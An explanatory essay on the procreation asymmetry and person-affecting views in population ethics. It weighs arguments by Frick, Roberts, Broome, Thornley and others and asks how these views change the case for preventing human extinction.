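# The Procreation Asymmetry and Person-Affecting Views on Extinction

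## What is the procreation asymmetry, and how does it challenge the astronomical-waste argument?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. One of its best-known claims is the procreation asymmetry, according to which a future person's misery is a strong moral reason not to create them, but their happiness is no moral reason to create them. Many people take this for granted when they think about having children. It has much larger consequences for human extinction, because one influential argument for preventing extinction rests almost entirely on the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist.

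Suppose a couple deciding whether to have a child learn from a genetic test that any child of theirs would live in constant pain, with nothing in the child's life to make up for it. Almost everyone would agree that they have a strong reason not to conceive, and that doing so would normally be a serious wrong. Now suppose the test finds nothing and the child would very probably have a good life. The couple may have the child if they want to, but few people think that choosing not to would go against a strong moral reason, let alone violate a duty.

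The asymmetry concerns only the reason that the child's own happiness would provide. The couple may have other reasons to have the child, such as wanting a family or giving a lonely daughter a brother. Here, as in Frick's (2014) *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, a "happy" life is one worth living and a "miserable" life is one not worth living (strictly, worse than no life at all), whatever the right theory of well-being turns out to be.

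Frick also separates a claim about reasons from a claim about the value of outcomes. The first is that the couple have a strong reason not to create the miserable child and no reason to create the happy one. The second is that a miserable life makes the world worse, but a happy life does not make it better. Someone could think that the happy child would improve the world and still deny that the couple have any reason to create it. Consequentialists, who work out what people ought to do from how good the results would be, tend to start with the claim about value, whereas Frick starts with the claim about reasons and derives the claim about value from it.

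On the strong version of the asymmetry, the child's future happiness gives the couple no reason to have the child. On the weak version, it gives them some reason, but a much weaker one than they would have to avoid creating a miserable child or to give the same benefit to someone who already exists. The difference between the versions hardly matters for one couple, but it matters a great deal when the number of possible children has twenty zeros.

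### Narveson's problem and McMahan's name for it

The modern discussion starts with Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson wanted to defend utilitarianism against the common objection that it implies a duty to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery.

The objection targets what philosophers now call the total view, on which we ought to maximize the expected sum of well-being. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, illustrate it with two worlds, one with 100 people at well-being level 10 and the other with 200 people at level 5. The total view ranks these worlds as equally good because each contains 1,000 units of well-being. On this view, it also doesn't matter whether extra well-being goes to an existing person or a new one. Creating a person at level 100 is better than raising an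 existing person from level 1 to level 100, since the first adds 100 units and the second only 99. The total view therefore implies that staying childless is normally wrong. It also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

Narveson's solution was to ask whose happiness increases when a happy child is born. Side effects aside, nobody who already exists becomes happier. Neither does the child, who had no earlier, less happy state. He imagined a king who tells his subjects that their general happiness is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will join the kingdom. The average does rise, but the existing subjects gain nothing. Narveson also compared having children to making promises, since people have a duty to keep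 the promises they make but no duty to make as many as they can.

Narveson found the case of the miserable child harder. If birth cannot make a child happier, it presumably cannot make a child unhappier, and he admitted that his conclusion would look peculiar. He answered that a duty to prevent suffering has the form "if anyone is suffering, relieve it". People can comply with it by ensuring that no sufferer exists, and they can break it only if one does. A couple therefore break this duty if they knowingly have a miserable child, but not if they have no child. At the end of the paper, Narveson himself concluded that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without.

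Fourteen years later, McMahan (1981) named the view "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review essay on a collection about obligations to future generations. He attributed it to common sense as well as to Narveson. His wording allowed for the weak version, since he wrote that a life's being worth living provides "no (or only a relatively weak)" moral reason to create it. McMahan doubted that Narveson's argument supported both halves of the Asymmetry. If coming into existence can neither benefit nor harm a child, that explains why the couple need not have the happy child, but it also means that no one can complain on the miserable child's behalf.

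### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

Narveson's approach is one of several person-affecting views, which judge acts by how they affect particular people and so don't require anyone to add happy people. If the couple decide not to have the happy child, their decision is worse for nobody. Narveson later summed up the idea in a slogan, that we want existing people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

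The slogan covers only half of the asymmetry, and a strict person-affecting view may not support the other half, that we have reason not to create a miserable child. On a strict view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If existing can never be better or worse for a person than not existing, then creating the miserable child makes nothing worse. To avoid this conclusion, as Chappell and colleagues point out, defenders have to allow that a life can be bad for the person living it even when it can't be compared with non-existence. But then a happy life could also be good for the person living it, which would reopen the case for the total view.

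Person-affecting views also face the non-identity problem. McMahan's example is a woman with a temporary condition that would leave any child she conceives now with a handicap. If she waits until it clears up, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, because it will come from a different egg and sperm. Suppose she does not wait, and the child's life is difficult but well worth living. She has not made that child worse off, because the child would otherwise never have existed. Most people still think she should have waited.

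The same thing happens with policies. Roberts (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, describes Parfit's case of a community that uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls far. But the policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people living in the depleted world would not have existed under conservation. If their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them.

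The asymmetry by itself does not settle these cases, because it is about whether to add a person, and McMahan's woman is choosing which person to add. A defender of the asymmetry needs a further principle to explain why the woman should wait, and the choice of principle will affect how much the far future matters.

### The astronomical-waste argument

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if humanity could one day fill a large part of the universe with happy people, every delay in developing the technology to do so forfeits an enormous number of happy lives. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase today usually mean the loss if humanity never gets there, above all because it has gone extinct. This version is one of the main arguments for longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*,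 describe as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a version of the argument with deliberately cautious numbers. They first estimate how many people will live in the future. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century, then 10^17 people would live over those ten million centuries, and the expected number is 10^14, or 100 trillion. Space settlement would make this number far higher.

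They also claim that what happens to people matters equally whenever it happens. Someone who could spare either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a century should spare the two.

The argument also requires that people can influence the future. The three authors compare the world to a golf ball blown about on a windy green. Most changes to its position don't last, but if it drops into the hole it stays there. Extinction is like the hole, so anyone who lowers the chance of extinction makes a lasting difference. They use an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could cut the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. One two-millionth of 100 trillion people is 50 million people, so the system would cost $400 per life saved. They argue that when the benefits are this large, people are morally required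 to make a small personal sacrifice to secure them.

Nearly all of the 50 million people counted in the phrase "per life saved" will never exist if the asteroid hits. Calling them saved assumes that making it possible for a happy person to exist counts in the same way as rescuing someone. That assumption holds on the total view, but anyone who accepts the strong asymmetry rejects it. They can still agree that the future may be vast, that dates do not matter and that asteroid defences work. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley acknowledge that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on one's moral view, and that on a person-affecting approach extinction "would not be so bad".

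How much hangs on the assumption is clearest in an example from Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. He compares a Good Future containing 10^20 flourishing lives with an Extinct Future containing none. Suppose someone can replace a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future. In expectation that adds

10^20 × 10^−9 = 10^11 lives,

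or 100 billion. About eight billion people are alive today, so on the total view this sliver of probability would justify destroying the well-being of every living person more than ten times over. On the asymmetry, the happiness of those 100 billion expected people creates no requirement to bring them about. Even in a straight choice between the two futures, with no effect on anyone else, it would be permissible to pick the empty one.

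The weak version weakens the astronomical-waste argument far less. If a new happy life counts for a hundredth of an existing one, Thomas's 100 billion expected lives are equivalent to one billion existing lives. That is no longer worth sacrificing everyone's well-being, but it would still justify almost any precaution a government might consider. With the more cautious numbers, however, the asteroid system now costs $40,000 per life-equivalent, much more than the best global health charities, which by the longtermists' own estimate save about four lives for £10,000. Someone who accepts the weak version therefore has to ask how weak the reason to create happy lives is and how big the future might be, while for someone who accepts the strong version, those lives don't count however many there are.

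### What the asymmetry leaves standing

Someone can accept the asymmetry without believing that only people alive today count, which is a much narrower view and harder to defend. The two people facing torture in a hundred years may not have been conceived yet, but if they are going to exist anyway, a believer in the asymmetry can agree that their pain matters as much as anyone's. The miserable child does not exist yet either, and under the asymmetry that child's suffering is a strong reason not to have the child. In his review, McMahan distinguishes future people, who will exist, from merely possible people, who might have existed but never will. Only merely possible people could be said to lose out under the asymmetry.

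The deaths of existing people therefore keep their full weight. An event that wiped out humanity this year would kill eight billion people, and preventing it would be as urgent as preventing anything else that kills as many. But the future lives that extinction would prevent no longer add to the total. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the asteroid system saves 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each, compared with $400 each when future lives are included.

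The quality of the lives that people will live anyway matters too. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley use this to argue that even people with person-affecting views should be longtermists, because climate damage could leave later generations worse off indefinitely, and powerful AI systems with the wrong values could shape human affairs for a very long time. But this argument faces the non-identity problem, because any policy large enough to change the far future will also change who lives in it, and after a few generations hardly anyone will be left who would have existed either way. Someone who thinks that McMahan's woman should wait for the healthier child can probably still accept the argument, but someone who thinks she need not wait has much less reason to.

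Under the asymmetry, future misery counts in full. According to Chappell and colleagues, people who hold a strict version may be unmoved by the absence of future generations and still think it critically important to avert a dystopia full of miserable lives. Yet even a very good future of 10^20 people would contain some lives not worth living, perhaps more than there are people alive today. If those lives count against the future and the happy ones do not count for it, extinction starts to look like the better outcome, a conclusion most defenders of the asymmetry would like to avoid.

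There may also be reasons to keep humanity going that don't depend on adding up well-being. Thomas accepts this possibility but doubts such reasons would justify anything like the sacrifices the total view requires. McMahan suspected in 1981 that many people accept such reasons, seeing no general duty to make sacrifices so that more happy people will exist but expecting sacrifices if humanity would otherwise die out.

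## Is there good reason to believe the asymmetry?

Many philosophers accept the asymmetry, or at least feel drawn to it, because it seems so natural. John Broome, whom Frick quotes, argued for almost fifteen years against the idea that adding happy people is neutral, and admits that he still finds it intuitive. He also points out that people who judge the value of safer roads routinely ignore the well-being of the survivors' descendants, even though it will add up to far more than the survivors' own. But philosophers may not be typical, and the few surveys on the question show less support for the asymmetry than one might expect.

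### Do people hold the asymmetry?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reported nine experiments, two of which were about adding one person to a world. In the first of these, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 to +100. They rated how much better or worse this world would be with one extra person at +100, and with one at −100. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "equally good", adding the happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding the unhappy person scored 3.08. The researchers had predicted that the unhappy person would move ratings further from 4, but the two differences, 1.06 and 0.92, were not significantly different from each other.

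The second experiment had 369 participants, each of whom judged the addition of either a happy or an unhappy person. When the world was otherwise empty, adding a happy person scored 5.64 and adding an unhappy person scored 2.38. When the world already held 10 billion neutral people, the scores were 4.74 and 3.14. The judgments were again symmetrical. Participants could also answer that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, but fewer than 2 percent did.

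An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarize, asked more directly about the couple's decision. Nearly 75 percent of respondents thought that a future child's happiness and suffering were both morally relevant to whether a couple should have another child, and only 15 percent thought that suffering alone was. Aaron (2022) rejects this result in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* because of confounding factors in the study.

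Something like an asymmetry did appear when the numbers grew. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 789 people compared civilizations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. With unhappy people, their preference for the smaller civilization grew stronger as the numbers rose. The astronomical-waste argument is about astronomical numbers, so this result might support the asymmetry more strongly than the other experiments count against it. However, the result may partly reflect worries about overcrowding, which some participants mentioned in their comments although the instructions had ruled it out.

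The experiments also measured judgments about value. Caviola and colleagues say their data don't settle whether people think anyone has a duty to create a happy child. But denying that duty would not be enough to defend the strong asymmetry, which also denies that the child's happiness is a reason to create them. Frick holds that people have at least some reason to choose the option that makes the world go better, though other considerations can outweigh it. If he is right, most participants were committed to rejecting the strong version, whether or not they would have said so.

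It is less clear how much this should worry a defender of the asymmetry. In the same research, people tended to prefer a civilization with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the first 1,000, apparently because the extra sufferers improved the average. Hardly any philosophers would take that preference as a guide to what is right. David Reinstein, summing up two expert evaluations of the research, called it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. Still, the surveys make it harder to assume that everyone already believes the asymmetry, so the case for it depends more on argument.

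### What an explanation has to explain

Frick sets out two challenges to the asymmetry. People have reasons to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives, so why is there no reason to benefit someone by creating them? And if the badness of a child's life counts against creating the child, why doesn't the goodness of a child's life count in favour?

Frick points out that we can't explain the asymmetry just by saying that harms matter more than benefits. The reason not to create a miserable person seems about as strong as the reason not to make an existing person miserable, but the reason to create a happy person seems much weaker than the reason to make an existing person happy, if there is such a reason at all. Giving harms more weight than benefits would not explain why only the reason concerning happiness is weaker when the person does not yet exist.

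A good explanation should also fit the judgment that McMahan's woman should wait for the healthier child. Several theories have difficulty with this because they explain the asymmetry by ignoring some people's well-being. If only people who exist now count, there is no reason to create the happy child, but also no reason to avoid creating the miserable one. If everyone's misery counts but only necessary people's happiness does, both halves of the asymmetry follow. But neither of the woman's possible children is a necessary person, so on this view she has no reason to prefer the happier one.

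Another option is to count only the people who actually end up existing. Frick tests it on a choice between creating J, who would live in agony for 25 years, and K, who would live in agony for 50. If the agent creates J, only J's interests count, so the agent should have created K, and vice versa. Yet creating J is plainly the less bad choice. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The parent trap*, find a further problem for theories that make an act's rightness or wrongness depend on whether the agent performs it. On such theories, the mere availability of a wrong option can require a parent to create happy people, even when doing so is worse for the parent.

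### Complaints and losses

Perhaps the simplest explanation of the asymmetry is that morality is about avoiding justified complaints. A miserable child can complain about having been created, but if a couple decides not to have a happy child, nobody exists to complain. Thornley finds this view deeply appealing but incomplete, because the asymmetry alone does not determine what people should do when they could create more than one person.

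Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, credits Parfit with both the complaint account and the main objection to it, the non-identity problem. If McMahan's woman does not wait, her child has nothing to complain about. Some defenders of the account accept that it can't explain why she should wait.

A critic of this account could also ask why complaints matter morally but gratitude does not. The happy child might be very glad to exist, and if the couple have a reason to avoid the complaint of a child who does not exist yet, they would seem to have a reason to bring about this gratitude too. Saying that only complaints matter states the asymmetry more generally, but someone who doubted the asymmetry could doubt the general claim for the same reason.

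According to Melinda Roberts's variabilism (2011), everyone matters, including people who will never exist, but not all of their losses do. In her sense, a person suffers a loss whenever someone could have brought about more well-being for them but brought about less. Even people who are never created can suffer losses, because Roberts, unlike Frick, thinks that existing with a good life can be better for someone than never existing. A loss counts morally only if the person exists in the outcome where they suffer it, and a gain counts only if it avoids a loss of that kind.

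Both halves of the asymmetry follow. A miserable child suffers a loss compared with not existing, and this loss counts because the child exists in the outcome where it occurs. A happy child whom the couple decide not to have also suffers a loss, but it does not count because the child does not exist in the outcome where it occurs.

Frick has two objections to variabilism. The first is that Roberts could just as well have made gains count wherever the person who enjoys them exists, which would have given the couple a reason to have the happy child. Roberts explains that she wanted a consistent principle that captures the asymmetry, and the reversed rule would not capture it. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the asymmetry is incoherent, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether the asymmetry is true. The second objection is the non-identity problem. The happier child the woman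 could have had loses out only in an outcome where that child never exists, so variabilism gives the woman no reason to wait. Roberts is willing to accept this and doubts that it is wrong to have the less happy child, which most people would find hard to believe.

### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks these theories go wrong by focusing on whose well-being matters rather than how it matters. He developed his answer in his thesis and then in the journal article *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (Frick 2020). On the total view, well-being should be promoted, if need be by adding happy people. Frick thinks hardly any other value works like this. Justice gives people strong reasons to treat each other fairly, but it would be absurd to create more people so that they could treat each other fairly. He also takes up Narveson's comparison with promises. People should not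 make promises they will break, but they have no reason to make more promises just because they would keep them.

He argues for the half of the asymmetry about happy people as follows. People's well-being matters only because the people themselves matter. A person matters because of certain properties, such as having interests and being able to choose goals. Someone who never exists has no properties. So if a possible child never exists, the absence of that child's happiness is not a moral concern. If there had been a reason to create the child just for the sake of that happiness, failing to act on it would have been a moral concern. Therefore there was no such reason.

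This leaves the miserable child. If reasons to give people good lives depend on their existing, it seems that the couple could have no reason to avoid having the miserable child until they had already had it. Frick's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of conditional reason:

- Narrow scope: if I create a person, then I have a reason to make their life worth living.
- Wide scope: I have a reason to make it true that, if I create a person, their life is worth living.

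With the narrow version, the reason appears only once there is a child, which is too late. With the wide version, the couple have a reason now, and what it favours is the truth of a whole "if–then" statement. That statement is false in only one case:

| What the couple do | Do they create a person? | Is that person's life worth living? | Do they meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no child | No | Does not arise | Yes |
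| Have a happy child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have a miserable child | Yes | No | No |

Frick needs rules of inference to get from the wide-scope reason to a reason for a particular action, and he proposes two. Let *p* stand for "I create a person" and *q* for "I make that person's life worth living".

1. If I have a reason to (if *p*, then *q*), and I can no longer change the fact that *p*, then I have a reason to do *q*.
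2. If I have a reason to (if *p*, then *q*), and I cannot change the fact that not-*q*, then I have a reason not to do *p*.

Suppose the genetic test shows that any child the couple had would suffer incurably. The couple can't make *q* true, so the second rule gives them a reason not to have a child. If the test finds nothing, neither rule gives them a reason to have one, because they meet the requirement equally well by staying childless. Once they have a child, they can no longer make *p* false, so the first rule gives them a reason to make the child's life worth living.

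On the account so far, a barely worthwhile life meets the requirement as well as a wonderful one. Frick therefore adds that people can meet a moral standard to different degrees. Someone who promises to be at the station at noon may keep the promise well enough by arriving a few minutes late, but keeps it better by arriving on time. Similarly, a pregnant woman who could easily give her child a very happy life instead of a moderately happy one has a reason to do so.

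Frick applies a further principle, the selection requirement, to McMahan's woman, who is choosing between different children. If someone is going to create one of two people with lives worth living, they have a reason to create the happier one *rather than* the less happy one. This reason is purely comparative, so it has no bearing on whether she should have a child at all. Frick compares her choice to one between a promise to one person that she could keep only partly and a promise to someone else that she could keep in full. She has a reason to prefer the second promise but no reason to make either.

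He supports the selection requirement by arguing that if someone exists, we have reason, for their own sake, to want their life to go as well as possible in absolute terms. This applies even to a child who could never have had a better life. By having the happier child, the woman brings the world closer to how she would ideally want it to be. His view improves on the complaint account and variabilism because it lets someone accept the asymmetry and still say that she should wait.

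### Does Frick's argument assume what it sets out to prove?

The table supports only half of the asymmetry. A statement of the form "if *p*, then *q*" is equivalent to "not both *p* and not-*q*". As Richard Yetter Chappell points out in *Against conditional beneficence*, having such a conditional as a goal therefore just means having the goal of avoiding one combination, which here is creating a person whose life isn't worth living. So the wide-scope requirement amounts to a reason not to create miserable people, which is the half of the asymmetry that almost everyone accepts. It doesn't show that there is no reason to create happy ones.

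Frick concedes that his idea of a moral standard is asymmetrical, and that relying on it directly would beg the question. He thinks he is entitled to it because he has already argued that nobody has a reason to create happy people. His use of the standard therefore depends on that earlier argument, and his critics focus on it.

If a person's absence means there is nobody for whom missing happiness could matter, it seems also to mean there is nobody for whom avoided misery could matter. Yet a couple who decide not to have a child who would be miserable act on a reason, even though the child never exists. In a note to the 2020 article, Frick answers by distinguishing the reasons people have *in* an outcome from the reasons they have *against* an outcome. In the outcome where they stay childless, the couple can have a reason against the outcome where the child exists and suffers, and that reason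 comes from the child in that other outcome.

Chappell accepts the distinction and applies it to the happy child. If a child's suffering in another outcome can count against that outcome, a child's flourishing in another outcome could count in favour of it. Frick considers only whether there would be anything to regret if the happy child never existed. Even if there were nothing to regret, there might be something to welcome if the child did exist. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) reach a similar verdict in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*. They find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, but think it explains the asymmetry only by relying on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates it. They also deny that the wide-scope principle helps.

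This objection seems to succeed. Frick's premises about people mattering and properties requiring existence are compatible with a reason to create happy people for the sake of the lives they would have. To rule out that reason, he has to add that only what would be regrettable can give people reasons, which is very close to claiming that complaints matter and gratitude doesn't.

Frick might appeal to the comparison with promises and justice, since it would be odd if well-being were the only value that called for more people. But promises may be a special case. According to Chappell, breaking a promise is bad and keeping it is merely neutral, so promises aren't worth multiplying for their own sake. Thinking of people in the same way implies that a human life can at best avoid being bad, which Chappell calls "appallingly nihilistic". That charge is harsh, since Frick starts from the idea that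 people matter, but the argument does show that the comparison works only for someone who already thinks new lives have no upside. Aaron also argues that neither promises nor justice give any evidence for the asymmetry over its rivals, and that the asymmetry doesn't follow from the idea of acting for people's sake.

Chappell also has doubts about the selection requirement. Suppose one possible child has a condition that limits how well their life could go, and would reach that limit. Another would have a much better life but fall slightly short of their potential. If each child's standard depended on what was possible for that child, the first would meet theirs better. Frick avoids this result by measuring all lives on a single absolute scale. But on that scale a happy chicken's life falls far short of a happy human's, and it is hard to see why anyone should regret this for the chicken's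 sake. Chappell suggests limiting the requirement to cases where the same scale naturally applies, such as a choice between two human children. With that limit, Frick still has an answer for McMahan's woman, though he hasn't given her a reason to believe the asymmetry.

### McMahan's objection and the weaker version

McMahan has raised a more general difficulty. Almost every good life contains some pain. If the pain counts against creating a person and the good things count for nothing, it would be wrong, other things equal, to have any ordinary child. As Aaron explains, McMahan saw that a defender of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by holding that the good in a life can cancel out the bad, making it permissible to have the child, without providing a reason to do so. Aaron compares the good to a lamppost, which can stop a dog tied to it from running away without pulling the dog in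 the opposite direction.

But the good in the lives of existing people clearly seems to give us reasons to act. McMahan wrote in 2009 that it would be "strikingly ad hoc" to say that the good in a life does this everywhere except in decisions about creating people. According to Frick, McMahan also holds that coming into existence with a good life can be good for a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Together, these points make it hard to see why the good in a new life should count for nothing.

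Aaron's own theory answers the charge by denying that there is ever a reason to promote the good, even for existing people, and holding that there are only reasons to prevent the bad. He counts unfulfilled potential as bad, and measures it by how well human lives in general can go. This gives him an answer to the non-identity problem, since a life of thirty happy years leaves more potential unfulfilled than a life of seventy. It also explains why it is worth making existing people happier, because doing so reduces the shortfall. However, a life falls short only because more good was possible. A critic could fairly suspect that the reason to prevent a shortfall is really a reason to promote the good, and that it doesn't apply to deciding whether to create someone only because a person who never exists has no shortfall.

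The alternative is to accept the weak asymmetry, on which the good in a new life provides a slight reason to create it. Aaron replies that the good would still, awkwardly, have to count for more when it cancels the bad than when it provides a reason. Imagine a life with 100 units of good and 20 of bad. If the good counted only a tenth as much in both roles, it would count as 10 against 20, and there would be a reason not to create a very good life. To avoid this, the good has to count in full when it cancels the bad and only a tenth as much when it provides a reason.

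So the weak version also needs a special rule, but its defenders do not have to show that a happy life counts for nothing. It also fits the finding that most people think adding a happy person makes the world better. If harms generally matter more than benefits, that could explain why the reason to create a happy child is weaker than the reason not to create a miserable one, but not why it is also weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already exists. This second comparison matters most for the astronomical-waste argument because it determines how many possible future lives would count for as much as one life saved today.

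## Can the asymmetry be part of a consistent theory, and what would that theory say about extinction?

People hold many moral beliefs they can't derive from anything deeper, so someone could keep believing the asymmetry without a good explanation of it. It would be harder to keep believing it if it contradicted something even more obvious, such as the claim that a world is better if someone in it is happier and nobody is less happy. Several arguments are meant to show such a contradiction, and they count more strongly against the claim about value than against the claim about what people ought to do.

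### Can adding a happy person be neutral?

The best-known argument is Broome's, from *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose Adam will exist whatever happens, while Eve will exist only if someone decides to create her. Write (10, 5) for the outcome in which Adam has well-being 10 and Eve has 5, and (10, –) for the outcome in which Adam has 10 and Eve never exists. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then:

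- (10, 5) is exactly as good as (10, –).
- (10, 8) is exactly as good as (10, –).

It follows that (10, 5) and (10, 8) are equally good. But they contain the same two people, Adam is equally well off in both, and Eve is better off in the second. So the second must be better, which is a contradiction.

So at most one level of well-being can be exactly neutral. If that level is 5, creating Eve at 8 improves the world, which defenders of the asymmetry wanted to deny. Broome wrote, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), "We do not think that just a single level of wellbeing is neutral".

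A defender can reply that "neutral" should mean "not comparable", so that the world with Eve is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without her. This blocks the proof, because two outcomes can both be incomparable with a third even if one of them is better than the other. But (9, 8) is better than (10, 1), since Adam has one unit less and Eve has seven more. If (9, 8) were worse than (10, –), then (10, 1) would also be worse than (10, –), which it is not, because adding Eve is neutral. So (9, 8) is not worse than (10, –), even though Adam is worse off.

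Broome calls this problem greediness. Adam's loss is bad and Eve's existence is neutral, so together they ought to be bad, yet the neutral addition cancels the loss. With a thousand new people in place of Eve, the same steps would cancel a loss of almost 7,000 units. Neutral additions can also cancel benefits. Since (11, 1) is worse than (10, 8), which is not better than (10, –), (11, 1) can't be better than (10, –) either, even though Adam gains. Most large policies affect how many people are born, so this kind of neutrality would often make it impossible to say whether a policy improved the world.

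Rabinowicz accepts the greediness and denies that it is a serious fault. He thinks two outcomes are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. One person may then care enough about Eve's life to think it makes up for Adam's loss, and another may not. This makes greediness easier to understand, but only by allowing people to value a new happy life for its own sake, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its happiness is no reason to create it.

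*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a gamble to argue that there is strong reason to reject views on which changes in population size make outcomes incomparable. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two possible people will exist. Under the first option, heads creates both people and tails creates neither. Under the second, heads creates only the first person and tails only the second, with slightly happier lives than under the first option. Each person has a half chance of existing under either option and does better under the second, so the second seems better overall. But the second option always creates one person, while the first creates two or none. If populations of different sizes are never comparable, the second option is better even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. A defender of incomparability would have to give up either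 the principle that what is better for each person is better overall, or the principle that a better gamble must have at least one outcome that is better than some outcome of the other gamble.

### Ought-judgments that go in a circle

The natural retreat is to stop ranking worlds and talk only about what people ought to choose. Thomas takes this route. He suggests that total well-being may be the right measure of how good an outcome is, even though people are not always required to bring about the better outcome. But judgments about choice have a difficulty of their own, which he illustrates with three options:

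| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Three judgments about these options form a cycle. Given only options 1 and 2, it seems one ought to choose 2, because Adam gains and the new people have good lives. Given only 2 and 3, one ought to choose 3, because the same people exist in both and their total well-being rises from 315 to 345. But given only 1 and 3, many believers in the asymmetry would say one ought to choose 1, because 3 costs Adam five units of well-being and nothing requires anyone to create Eve and Cain.

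The last judgment depends on what Thomas calls a hard view, on which creating happy people can't justify any cost to necessary people, who exist whichever option someone chooses. On a soft view, creating happy people can justify such a cost if total well-being does not fall, so either 1 or 3 is permissible. This removes the cycle, but the soft view still requires choosing 2 over 1 and 3 over 2, though not 3 over 1. Thomas does not think this refutes the asymmetry, since many moral theories that aren't about producing the best outcome have similar features. But he agrees that "better than" can't be cyclical, so these judgments can't be about which outcome is better.

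Tomi Francis has used a similar structure to argue that adding happy people is good. Elliott Thornley's *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024) presents it with a hundred existing people and ten billion possible ones. In A, only the hundred exist, at welfare level 40. In B, everyone exists, at level 41. In C, the hundred are at 40 and the ten billion are at 100. B is better than A and C is better than B, so C is better than A, although the hundred are no better off in C than in A.

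Michael St. Jules, replying to Thornley, suggested a two-step rule that avoids this result. Under this rule, we first discard any option that is worse than another with the same people in it, which removes B. We then choose what is best for the hundred people, who do equally well in A and C. Thornley finds this more plausible as a defence of choosing A than as a reason to deny that B is better than A.

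### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley also argues against views that are only about choice. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) starts with a choice between creating Amy at wellbeing level 1 and creating Bobby at wellbeing level 100. Narrow views, such as Roberts's, permit either option, while wide views, such as Frick's, require creating Bobby. Thornley argues that both kinds of view face problems.

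For narrow views, the trouble comes when someone adds a third option:

1. Create only Amy, at 1.
2. Create only Bobby, at 100.
3. Create both, at 10 each.

If option 1 is still permissible, people are allowed to choose it even though option 3 is better for Amy, adds only a good life and leaves everyone equal. If option 3 is permissible, people are allowed to reduce Bobby's well-being from 100 to 10 just to add a mediocre life. If neither is permissible, only option 2 is, so adding option 3 has made option 1 wrong even though option 3 is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a diner who orders apple pie, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

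St. Jules replied that the diner seems odd because nobody can think of a reason for the switch, whereas there is one on a narrow view. The third option gives Amy a way to be better off, but choosing it would be unfair to Bobby. This reply seems reasonable, and requiring Bobby alone is the easiest of the three verdicts to accept.

To test wide views, Thornley splits the choice between two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from existing at welfare level 100. Someone who pulls both has created Amy instead of Bobby. If the levers are tied together, so that the agent must pull both or neither, a wide view forbids pulling them. If they are separate, each lever only determines whether one happy person is added, so either choice should be permissible.

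If the wide view permits pulling both levers one after the other, then creating only Amy is wrong when the levers are tied together with string but permissible when they are not. If the view forbids it, then whether someone may have a child can depend on decisions from decades earlier. Someone who once declined to have an extremely happy child might be forbidden to have a slightly less happy one now, however wonderful that child's life would be. Thornley shows that if neither the string nor the past matters, pulling the right lever is always wrong, so people are required to create Bobby after all.

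Defenders have tried to explain why tying the levers together with string might matter. Olle Risberg suggested that it removes the options of creating both people or neither. Thornley replies with a case in which four buttons offer the options of creating only Amy, only Bobby, both or neither. Risberg's explanation would permit creating only Amy in this case, even though one could create only Bobby instead, which no one who holds a wide view should accept.

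St. Jules proposed judging whole plans in advance, so that a plan ending with Amy alone is wrong whenever a plan ending with Bobby alone is available. Once someone has pulled the left lever, they can no longer end with Bobby alone, so they may either pull the right lever or leave it. This makes the wide view consistent, but Thornley asks for whose sake anyone should commit to such a plan. The commitment does nothing for Amy, and if it is good for Bobby to exist, that looks like a reason to create him in the simple case too. Lukas Gloor answers that creating only Amy, when creating Bobby would have been just as easy, shows a careless disregard for possible people. That may explain why the person deserves criticism, but Thornley doubts that such attitudes determine which acts are permissible.

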